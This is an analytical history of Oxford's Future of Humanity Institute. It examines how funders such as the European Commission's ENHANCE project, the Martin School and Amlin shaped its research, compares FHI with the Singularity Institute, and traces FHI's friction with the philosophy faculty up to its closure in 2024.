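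Bostrom had a reason to say what he did both times. The readers of a 2006 progress report presumably included the School that had just given FHI its grant, and they would not have liked hearing that the institute chose its research to suit funders. In 2011 he was writing to people who might give unrestricted funds, so it suited him to blame the lack of them. He may well have believed both statements, but FHI's actions, and the order in which it took them, are better evidence than either.

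### What the European Commission paid for

The European Commission had chosen the subject of ENHANCE before FHI existed. In 2004 it invited proposals for ethics research on several topics, including the enhancement of "human mental and physical capacities", according to the project's entry on CORDIS. Bostrom helped write the application in 2005, and the project ran from 2006 to 2008.

Ruud ter Meulen, who directed the Centre for Ethics in Medicine at the University of Bristol, coordinated the ENHANCE project. The Stockholm Bioethics Centre and an Oxford team made up of FHI and the Uehiro Centre took part. The project covered four kinds of enhancement: cognition, mood, physical performance in sport, and longer life. Oxford took cognition, and *EU ENHANCE project* (2006), a blog post from March of that year, gives FHI's special assignment as "ethics in cognitive enhancement".

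The partners had promised the Commission four things. They would document the scientific advances, evaluate them from a philosophical, ethical and social perspective, make policymaking easier, and help the public understand the debate. They were to do this through literature searches, workshops, a conference, academic and popular articles, and a website. Sandberg did much of Oxford's part:

- He created the project's website in March 2006. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Anders Sandberg*, he was also responsible for its public outreach.
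- He helped to organise workshops on cognitive enhancement in May 2006 and March 2007.
- He wrote reports in 2007 that defined enhancement, reviewed the technologies for improving cognition and reviewed the ethical topics, as the Future of Humanity Institute's *Publications* (2007) records.

The second workshop was probably part of a larger meeting in Stockholm. The Stockholm Bioethics Centre's notice for the meeting, *Enhancing Human Capacities*, gives the dates as 27 to 30 March without a year, and Timelines Wiki puts the workshop on 27 and 28 March 2007. The Stockholm centre and the Uehiro Centre organised the meeting, and Bostrom and Savulescu were among the speakers. Two Swedish research funders helped pay for it. The organisers expected the project's results to "crystallize in policy directives for the member States".

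The project's main book, *Enhancing Human Capacities*, edited by Savulescu, ter Meulen and Kahane (2011), came out three years after the funding ended and is more than 550 pages long. A note on ter Meulen at Schweitzer Online, a German bookseller, connects most of the book with ENHANCE. The book has five chapters on cognition. Sandberg wrote the introductory one and co-wrote another with Savulescu, and Bostrom and Rebecca Roache wrote a third, on public policy.

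### Who paid Anders Sandberg?

The Commission's money had its clearest effect on FHI by bringing Sandberg to Oxford. He worked with the institute from January 2006, but FHI does not seem to have paid him at first. His page on the Oxford philosophy faculty's website, *Anders Sandberg*, lists him as a researcher at the Uehiro Centre "as part of the ENHANCE project" in 2006 and 2007, and dates his FHI fellowship from 2007. An early biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Anders Sandberg*, also describes him as a postdoctoral assistant on ENHANCE at the Uehiro Centre, and as a research associate of FHI, which was an unpaid position.

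The job interview of July 2005 may therefore have been for the European post. This would also explain why Sandberg later left ENHANCE out of his breakdown of FHI's income, since at least his own salary went through the Uehiro Centre. FHI benefited from a full-time researcher in its first year without paying him out of the School's grant.

Sandberg says openly that the team set out to produce the "deliverables" promised to the funder while "creating a protected space" for the questions that really interested them. This could work because a funder can see reports, events and publications much more easily than how a researcher spends the week. If a review of memory-enhancing drugs took three days a week, the researcher could spend the other two on something else, provided the review arrived on time.

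He does not say which research outside its remit ENHANCE supported. Brain emulation is a good candidate. FHI held a workshop on it in May 2007, around the time Sandberg was moving from one post to the other, and he and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* in 2008. Copying a whole brain into a computer goes well beyond the project's subject, which was current and imminent ways to improve human memory or attention. The Commission might have disliked the arrangement, but it received its reports, workshops and website, and eventually a large book.

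### Did the grant create the interest in enhancement?

The Future of Humanity Institute's founding web page of 2005 devoted two of its four programmes to enhancement, a year before the European money arrived. This timing is weaker evidence than it seems that the institute chose the subject independently of the funding, because Bostrom was also helping with the grant application in 2005. Both the page and the European project covered cognition, mood and longer life, and Bostrom may have had the application in mind when he planned the institute.

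The Commission offered money for work that Bostrom was already doing. He had helped to found the World Transhumanist Association in the late 1990s, and in 2004 he and Savulescu were already lecturing on enhancement.

The grant also did not keep enhancement at the top of FHI's agenda. By October 2006, according to Timelines Wiki, Bostrom was describing three "work streams": enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying big questions. Enhancement had gone from two of four programmes to one of three streams during ENHANCE's first year. On its website, FHI described itself in 2005 and 2007 as studying how technology might change the human condition. By October 2008 it said only that it brought "excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity". Sandberg, who collected these versions, finds the last one bland, and it may reflect nothing more than uninspired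 writing.

FHI also kept studying enhancement after the grant ended. It held a workshop and a symposium on cognitive enhancement between 2008 and 2010, and Sandberg worked for years with Uehiro Centre colleagues on drugs that might strengthen or weaken romantic love. If FHI had taken up enhancement only for the money, it would have had little reason to continue.

The publication dates of its papers cannot prove this by themselves, because journals are slow. *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg's survey of the field, was published in June 2009, after the ENHANCE project had ended, but the journal had received it in August 2006. The later workshops are better evidence, though one may have taken place in the project's last months.

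Sandberg gives two reasons why FHI moved on from enhancement around 2010, neither of them about money. The effects expected from enhancement over the next few years had come to seem small compared with those of AI and global catastrophes, and the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. But he was writing in 2024, when AI was famous and the choice looked wise, and he may remember the decision as neater than it was.

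### Counting the early papers

FHI's own report for November 2005 to July 2007 lists 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations, with another 32 journal papers in preparation. Sandberg, who cites these figures, calls the institute "very prolific" in this period.

The figures are almost implausibly high. Bostrom, Sandberg, Roache, Hillerbrand and Shackel worked a combined total of at most about six years in those months, because two of the five arrived only in December 2006. FHI's manager later thought four papers a year typical of one researcher, and at that rate they would have written at most about 24. FHI may have counted papers by its unpaid associates, and it must have counted some that its members had written before the institute opened. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark published a short paper on doomsday catastrophes in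 *Nature* in December 2005, only weeks after the count began, so they had almost certainly finished it before then.

It is impossible to say what share of the 40 papers came from a grant. Sandberg's "fair amount" is a guess without a number. The writings most clearly connected with ENHANCE are the 2007 reports and the chapters in the 2011 book, none of which is a journal paper from the period counted. The survey of cognitive enhancement was still with the journal in July 2007, so it would have been among the papers in preparation.

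Even a single publication, such as the 2011 book, can be hard to assign to one funder. The Wellcome Collection's library in London lists the volume, by Savulescu and colleagues, as the output of a grant to Savulescu from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. Much of the book came out of ENHANCE, which the Commission had funded. James Martin's School was probably paying Bostrom when he wrote his chapter. All three funders could reasonably have claimed some credit for the book, but nobody could work out each one's share.

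### From catastrophic risk to AI

No funder set the subject of FHI's early work on catastrophes. Bostrom and Hillerbrand planned a workshop on existential risk for autumn 2007. The conference on global catastrophic risks followed in July 2008, and the book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković came out that September. There is no sign of a large grant for any of this. FHI had only a handful of researchers, and most of its money came from the School, which let it choose its own research.

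This supports part of what Bostrom told donors in 2011, since FHI did use general money for one of its central subjects. But it also shows that a shortage of such money did not stop the work. Outside funders sometimes paid for research on risk as well. Anders Sandberg also worked on robust risk estimation as a research fellow of AXA, the French insurer, according to the World Economic Forum's page on him.

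AI research came later, and the gap between it and its funding was shorter. The dates in the table come mainly from Sandberg and Timelines Wiki.

| Date | Research on AI | Money and posts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | AI is one of several topics at the conference on catastrophic risks | |
| 2009 | Bostrom starts a book on existential risk, and its AI chapter keeps growing | |
| 2010 | FHI publishes a technical report by Stuart Armstrong on AI safety | The School approves FutureTech in August |
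| January 2011 | FHI holds its first conference devoted to AI | |
| September 2011 | | FutureTech launches and Armstrong becomes a research fellow |
| 2012 | FHI holds a second AI conference in December | Daniel Dewey starts on a donor's money |
| September 2013 | FHI hosts a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | |

The School approved FutureTech five months before the January 2011 conference that is often treated as the start of FHI's turn to AI. Bostrom circulated an early draft of *Superintelligence* at the conference, and Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded company DeepMind, spoke there. Because the approval came first, the conference does not show that FHI turned to AI before it had any prospect of funding.

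The book does show this. Bostrom needed only his own time to write it, and he had meant to write about existential risk in general. Sandberg recalls that the AI chapter got "out of hand" because the problem proved deeper than Bostrom had expected. If Bostrom had been hoping to please a funder of AI research, he would have planned a book about AI from the start. He may have been preparing his proposal to the School while he wrote, but FutureTech covered future technology as a whole, and he had been writing about dangerous machines since at least 2002.

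Armstrong's case is similar. He wrote *Utility Indifference*, a 2010 report on making an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world, the year before FHI hired him. His post let him do much more of the kind of research he had already begun.

FHI's technical reports show the same change of subject. The first report of 2008, listed first in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers*, gave the results of Sandberg and Bostrom's survey of people at the catastrophic risks conference. According to *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*, the first report of 2013 was a model of competition between teams developing AI, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The change was not complete, since one of Armstrong's 2012 reports was about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence.

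The new money mostly affected how many people worked on AI, but it also affected who they were. In the 2011 discussion, Shulman pointed out that donors who cared about machine intelligence could pay for a post defined by that subject, and that they would find its results easier to follow. Alexander Tamas paid for Dewey's fellowship on much the same principle. In 2014 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's manager, told Beckstead that Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important. Dewey had this freedom partly because he agreed with his donor, and a philosopher who had lost interest in AI could not have used the same money so freely.

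FutureTech also led FHI to study automation and employment, a subject Bostrom might never have chosen. The programme's interests included the social effects of technology, and Carl Frey worked on the subject during his time there. He and Michael Osborne produced the widely quoted estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk. Sandberg says the programme developed "in unexpected directions", and the jobs research later moved to a separate programme at the School.

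### The insurer's question

Amlin's project on errors shared by insurers' risk models is the best example of a funder choosing a subject for the institute. The insurer brought the problem to FHI, which needed the money to keep its researchers.

The Amlin project took up much of the staff's attention. A photograph from January 2014 in Sandberg's history shows a team of seven, including Bostrom, Sandberg and Armstrong, when FHI's budget paid for 12 staff. Not all seven worked on the project full time, but Armstrong, whom FHI had hired for technical research on AI safety, was soon writing a report on insurance models with Sandberg and Beckstead. Probably none of the three would have picked the subject if Amlin had not been paying.

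The work had some connection with FHI's other interests. Sandberg, Hillerbrand and Toby Ord had already written about what happens when a risk calculation is itself wrong, and insurers face a version of the same problem. In 2015 the project produced a scoring system for the danger that one faulty model could pose to a whole market. Even so, FHI later handed the research over to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford, whereas it had stayed interested in enhancement for years after the European grant.

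According to Beckstead, by 2014 institutional funders placed "fairly substantial constraints" on most of FHI's researchers, though the researchers could still largely work on what they thought most important. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that some of the best researchers could spend much more of their time on those questions if unrestricted money paid their salaries. Bostrom's 2011 complaint therefore describes the institute of 2013–14 rather well, since by then project money had replaced the School's core grant.

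FHI's later history gives a rough idea of what it would have done with more freedom. When Open Philanthropy made large grants in 2017 and 2018, FHI expanded its work on AI governance and biological risks. It did not return to insurance or start another big programme on enhancement, as one would expect if Bostrom had been sincere about his preferences. But AI had advanced so much in the meantime that FHI in 2006, even with no worries about money, might have looked quite different from FHI in 2018. Open Philanthropy was also interested in AI and biological risks, so its grants do not show whether FHI would have followed its own judgement against a funder's.

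### Records that would settle the matter

FHI's grant applications, especially the failed ones, would be the best evidence of how much funders influenced its research. Their influence was great if Bostrom and his colleagues applied for money in many unrelated fields and dropped each subject as soon as a funder said no, and much smaller if they kept applying to study the same few subjects and carried on without a grant. Dated drafts would show whether anyone changed a proposal to suit a particular funding call.

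The unpublished progress reports for institutional funders would also help, because they would show what each funder expected and what FHI told it about the results. In 2014 FHI was still willing to send them to individuals who asked. Someone could also list the funders acknowledged in each of the 40 early papers. This would give the percentage of papers each funder had helped pay for, but not the percentage whose topics depended on the funding, since a researcher can thank the Commission for a paper that she would have written anyway.

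Records of how people divided their time would be better evidence of whether the funding decided what was studied. The most useful would be Sandberg's for 2006 and 2007, if he kept any, because they would show how many days a week he spent on the European project and how many on the "protected space" beside it.

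## Was a university a good home for it?

Being part of Oxford gave the Future of Humanity Institute the university's name and access to academic grants, but it also had to follow the university's rules. The Singularity Institute in California had none of these. It could hire a self-taught writer and publish what it liked without asking a faculty. Around 2009 the two groups were about the same size and shared many concerns, so potential donors compared them.

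### What Oxford offered

Joshua Fox, commenting on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, wrote that being at a prestigious university made FHI's message more credible and helped it recruit staff and raise money. An official who has no time to check the argument in a warning about human extinction goes by who sent it, and will probably not read very far if the group is unknown.

FHI said in its report for 2008 to 2010 that Bostrom or Sandberg had advised the UK Home Office, the prime minister's office in Singapore and IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. It also received more requests to visit than it had room for. Those it accepted included the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer. But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to Oxford's name, since the Singularity Institute's annual conference also attracted Chalmers.

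Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which gave a new subject a respectable first textbook. The Press belongs to the university, but it publishes scholars from all over the world and might have accepted the book even if Bostrom had worked elsewhere.

Oxford also sheltered work on odd topics. In 2018 Bostrom wrote a poem, "FHI at Oxford", which Sandberg reprints. Bostrom first complains about a creaky wheel that takes a thousand years to turn and about rules that prevent change, but then finds in this inefficiency "spaces and hiding places" where fragile weeds can bloom. He describes the institute's members as superheroes whose spandex costumes blend in with the scholarly gowns. Sandberg uses a similar image in a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), comparing Oxford to a coral reef with nooks where colourful fish can hide.

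Both men were fond of the place and often used metaphors, but FHI's publications support their accounts. In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg published a paper on how intelligent life might spread between galaxies. Bostrom wrote about ethics in an infinite universe. Neither Sandberg nor Ough names a subject that the faculty forbade in these years. A researcher without a university could have written the same papers, but would have had more trouble getting anyone to take them seriously.

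### What it cost

University appointment rules kept FHI from hiring people without conventional credentials, and pay scales limited what it could offer everyone else. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who started as an unpaid intern doing office chores and later became a low-level administrator, on a salary Bostrom described as next to nothing. This happened after 2013, but the pay scales were in place before then.

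Oxford was also slow. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and charities, and hold conferences without taking each plan through the university. He told Ough that the faculty had "a very different cultural mindset", which he caricatured as hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy, waiting forty years for that person to retire and then hiring another.

The faculty had a sensible reason to work like this. Students need to learn about Aristotle every year, and a bad permanent appointment can last for decades. But FHI's posts lasted two or three years, so delays did it proportionately more harm. The wait of nearly eight months for Eric Mandelbaum, for instance, was a third as long as his contract. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI once lost a recruit because the faculty was so slow, though Ough does not say when.

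Oxford's caution about subjects was less direct. Researchers who knew they would need papers that other philosophers could recognise might avoid some topics without any ban. An idea about the distant future might suit a blog or a technical report better than a journal, but a fellow with eighteen months left on his contract had good reason to write the journal article first. The Martin School, by contrast, asked how research could change the world. FHI therefore had to satisfy two hosts with different ideas of success, and a policy briefing that pleased the School did little to help a young philosopher get his next job.

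### Kaj Sotala's comparison

In September 2011 Kaj Sotala, who was deciding where to send his donations, compared what FHI and the Singularity Institute had achieved from 2008 to 2010. In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* he counted only concrete outputs, not successes such as hiring staff or raising money. He used FHI's achievement report, but the Singularity Institute had no equivalent, so he took most of its record from its blog. He took citation counts from Google Scholar, which includes self-citations.

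| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations | 59 to the 22 articles | 1 |
| Lectures | 95, including conference presentations | Not counted, apparently far fewer |
| Media appearances | About 100 since January 2009 | Not counted, apparently far fewer |
| Events | Two on cognitive enhancement, one on governance | Singularity Summits in all three years, among others |
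| Online writing | Not counted | Yudkowsky's Sequences, LessWrong |
| Income | About $711,000, October 2008 to September 2009 | $426,000 in 2008, $628,000 in 2009 |

Sotala found FHI's achievements "a lot more impressive overall" than the Singularity Institute's, though he noted that FHI focused less on AI. The difference in funding was too small to explain this. If the Singularity Institute's income arrived evenly through each year, it received about $578,000 in the twelve months for which FHI's figure is known, so FHI had roughly a quarter more. FHI also had to pay Oxford for its rooms and services. The Singularity Institute had three salaried staff in both 2008 and 2009, while FHI had only two researchers for half of the period.

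The citations are much weaker evidence than they look. A survey of cognitive enhancement by Bostrom and Sandberg received 39 of the 59. It came out in a journal in 2009, but Bostrom had put a draft on his website in 2006, so other scholars had three extra years to cite it. The other 21 articles had 20 citations in total, or about one each. "Probing the Improbable", the paper on errors in risk calculations, received five of those, and none of the rest had more than three. Sotala saw the problem and gave the total without the survey. He also added 15 citations for the 2008 report on brain emulation, which FHI had left off its list.

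A good survey of enhancement would also soon be cited, because bioethicists were already arguing about the subject in journals. Hardly anyone was writing academic papers about existential risk, so even an excellent one might go uncited for years. David Althaus, another commenter, pointed out that several of FHI's staff did not work mainly on existential risk, so the total could mislead a donor who cared about that. The citations show that FHI could succeed by ordinary academic standards, but most were for work that Sotala's readers cared less about.

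Sotala was also comparing slightly different periods. FHI's report covered two years, probably from the summer of 2008 to the summer of 2010, whereas he counted three calendar years of the Singularity Institute's work. His list of FHI's events omits its large conference on catastrophic risks in July 2008. The three books he took from the report were two titles, one listed in both hardback and paperback and the other a reissue of a book from 2002. He did not count *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Correcting for all this would probably make the comparison more favourable to FHI.

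The comparison would favour the Singularity Institute more if it included the institute's online writing. In these years Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a series of essays on reasoning and AI that runs to about a million words. Sotala suspected that the Sequences might have had more impact than all of the two groups' articles combined, but he had no way to measure it. One reader objected that scholars can cite an academic paper and be taken seriously, which is harder with a blog, but also warned that people may give citations too much weight because they are easier to count than converts.

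The events are also hard to compare. The Singularity Summits were meant for a wide audience, and Carl Shulman recalled close to a thousand people at a recent one in New York, including scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. FHI's meetings were small academic workshops. The Summits could win more supporters and donors than the workshops but were less likely to lead to papers.

Even perfect figures would not show what Oxford contributed, because the two groups had different staff, subjects and aims. Bostrom had published a scholarly book and several well-known papers before FHI existed, and he would probably have kept publishing wherever he was employed to do so. A university did give practical help with the most-cited paper, since Sandberg came to Oxford on a European research project about enhancement.

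Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the Singularity Institute, replied that the two groups were "quite nicely complementary". FHI could bring academic credibility and funding to reducing existential risk, and it produced peer-reviewed papers, university-press books and conferences. The Singularity Institute was freer to do "weird things". His examples included *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction, which no Oxford panel would have accepted as research but which drew readers to the institute's ideas about clear thinking. Muehlhauser was glad to work for the more flexible group, but he knew of no other philosophy institute that had published as much original and important work as quickly as FHI had.

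This is a better answer than a ranking, because each group was already using what the other did well. Yudkowsky had written for the academic volume that Bostrom edited, and LessWrong had grown out of a blog that FHI supported. Yudkowsky would probably have had no job in AI risk research if all of it had been done at universities. Having some researchers at universities also made the subject harder for civil servants and philosophers to ignore. Muehlhauser's argument does not settle where the next donation should go, though, because that depends on which group could do more with extra money.

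### A second attempt, at Cambridge

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's manager, did much of the work of setting it up and became its founding executive director. Sandberg calls him instrumental in its creation and says he could work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge.

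Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked for Bostrom as a manager, has said that he took the job of helping to start a centre at another university somewhat reluctantly, with Bostrom's encouragement. Bostrom had dealt with Oxford's rules for seven years by then, so his encouragement suggests that he did not think universities were hopeless for this kind of research.

The new centre at Cambridge had the same main subject as FHI, but Ó hÉigeartaigh had less control over it than Bostrom had over FHI. Bostrom was a professor who had founded his institute and set its direction. Ó hÉigeartaigh was far more junior, and his centre already had a board of senior professors, most of whom had not been involved in the field and saw it differently from him. By his account, he had to carry out a shared plan and was one of many people who shaped it. In 2015 he talked to Bostrom about resigning, and Bostrom persuaded him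 to stay.

The Cambridge centre outlasted FHI, so a group that studies human extinction can survive under university rules. People disagree about whether the centre's work was as good. After FHI closed, one critic argued that Bostrom had kept his institute's integrity while other groups in a similar position gave way to academic and political pressure. Ó hÉigeartaigh denied that this described Cambridge, but he agreed that the centre was quite different from the one he would have built. Its board of professors probably gave it more supporters in the university, and also gave more people a say in the research.

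### The freeze and the closure

FHI's relations with Oxford eventually broke down. It had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. The donation behind its 2018 grant of £13.3 million was then the largest in the philosophy faculty's history. From 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, apart from exceptions that FHI negotiated. Much of the grant remained unspent. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

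FHI's staff mostly blamed the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by its bureaucracy. In a statement that the Oxford Times quoted, Bostrom spoke of a pressure to conform and of "death by bureaucracy". Every former member of staff whom Ough interviewed believed that the faculty or university meant the freezes to stifle FHI's work. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and had an offer of philanthropic money to pay for outside software engineers. Getting the university to accept the grant proved too difficult, so the expansion never happened.

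The other explanation is that FHI neglected its hosts. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there from 2011, wrote after the closure that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought Bostrom's handling of the faculty was probably the largest cause of the outcome. In his view, Bostrom was right to defend FHI's intellectual independence but also fought over fonts, cups and procedures that had little to do with it. He advised anyone doing strange research to be easy to deal with in other ways.

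Ó hÉigeartaigh had seen FHI's relationship with the university more closely than most people, but he admitted he was frustrated, and he left well before the worst years. A later administrator, who had done the same kind of work for three and a half years, divided the blame differently. Still, Sandberg concedes much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case, writing that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and several times made serious missteps in its messages to other parts of Oxford. This is strong evidence, since Sandberg was loyal to the institute and had no reason to invent faults.

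Some of the offences Ough collected were minor. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges. None of these offences would justify closing an institute, but each one took up somebody's time.

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". On this view, FHI would have had trouble with the faculty even if it had been very polite, because the faculty had to spend time administering work that it did not especially value.

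The university has said almost nothing about why it closed FHI. Its statement in the Oxford Times said that it regularly considered the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. A different statement, printed in the student newspaper Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Neither statement mentions the freeze or any complaint. Bostrom told Ough that the university gave him a plainer reason, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

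This explanation is plausible for the years when FHI was growing. FHI became larger than the faculty that had to process its contracts, grants and visas, and Sandberg says the faculty's limited capacity to hire was one reason so much of the 2018 grant went unspent. The explanation is less convincing for 2024, because FHI had lost many of its staff since the freeze and there was much less to manage. A shortage of administrators also does not explain why the faculty could not use some of FHI's money to employ more of them, and Oxford has not said whether anyone considered this.

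The freeze began before the scandal over Bostrom's racist email, so the scandal could not have caused it. Bostrom wrote the email in 1996, and he apologised for it in January 2023, when it became public. The university suspended him while it investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. It also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. In the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone Oxford had consulted in an earlier review of FHI wrote that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the scandal.

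The same faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good in the long run and kept recruiting when FHI could not. Ough calls it "less zany" and "more academically legible". The faculty could therefore manage a second institute with broad questions and philanthropic money, which is evidence that it was not simply hostile to such work. But, as Bowerman's remark suggests, the faculty may have found the Global Priorities Institute easier to accept because its papers looked more like ordinary philosophy and economics.

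The two explanations are compatible. When an institute treats procedures as obstacles, its administrators have more to correct and less reason to do favours. They apply the rules more strictly, and the institute then tries harder to get round them. The order of events in Ough's account fits this pattern. FHI asked its largest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. Without the faculty's account, it is unclear how much weight each side deserves.

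### What was already wrong by 2013

FHI's friction with administrators began early. When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011, people at FHI regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted. Ó hÉigeartaigh arranged to meet him once a month and learned that FHI could do nearly all of what it wanted, but sometimes had to follow a process it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Skipping these steps had created a lot of extra work for the administrator. He later worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and one Easter Monday he helped sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

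This is Ó hÉigeartaigh's own account and it reflects well on him, but it still shows that FHI's neglect of the relationship began at least nine years before the freeze, and that one person with some patience could repair much of the damage. That was possible partly because FHI was small. A monthly conversation can cover the problems of seven researchers, but probably not those of 40 staff with visitors, students and several large grants. By the time FHI had grown to that size, Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone to Cambridge. Sandberg says that FHI kept its informal structure for too long as it grew and "somewhat failed" to replace it gracefully.

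FHI was also limited from the start in whom it could hire. This became a bigger problem as it moved from philosophy into AI and biology, because its best candidates increasingly came from other disciplines.

The mismatch Bowerman described between what FHI and the faculty valued was less of a problem before 2013. In 2012 Armstrong still said that FHI judged itself largely by accepted papers and conference attendance, which the faculty would have understood. FHI also depended on academic funders, who expected academic results. Ough writes that the mismatch grew as FHI attracted money with fewer obligations, the kind of money Bostrom had asked for in 2011. This money freed his researchers to work on what they thought important, but it also removed one of their reasons for producing what the faculty valued.

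Later growth also gave parts of FHI a realistic alternative to Oxford. Its AI governance programme, which began in 2017 and became its largest team, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and did well as an independent organisation. By then it had philanthropic support and a reputation. In 2013, FHI depended mainly on a grant from the Martin School, which supported only teams within the university, and on an agreement with an insurer. Leaving Oxford would have ended the grant and might have ended the agreement. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI, but the years he gave were 2019 and 2020.
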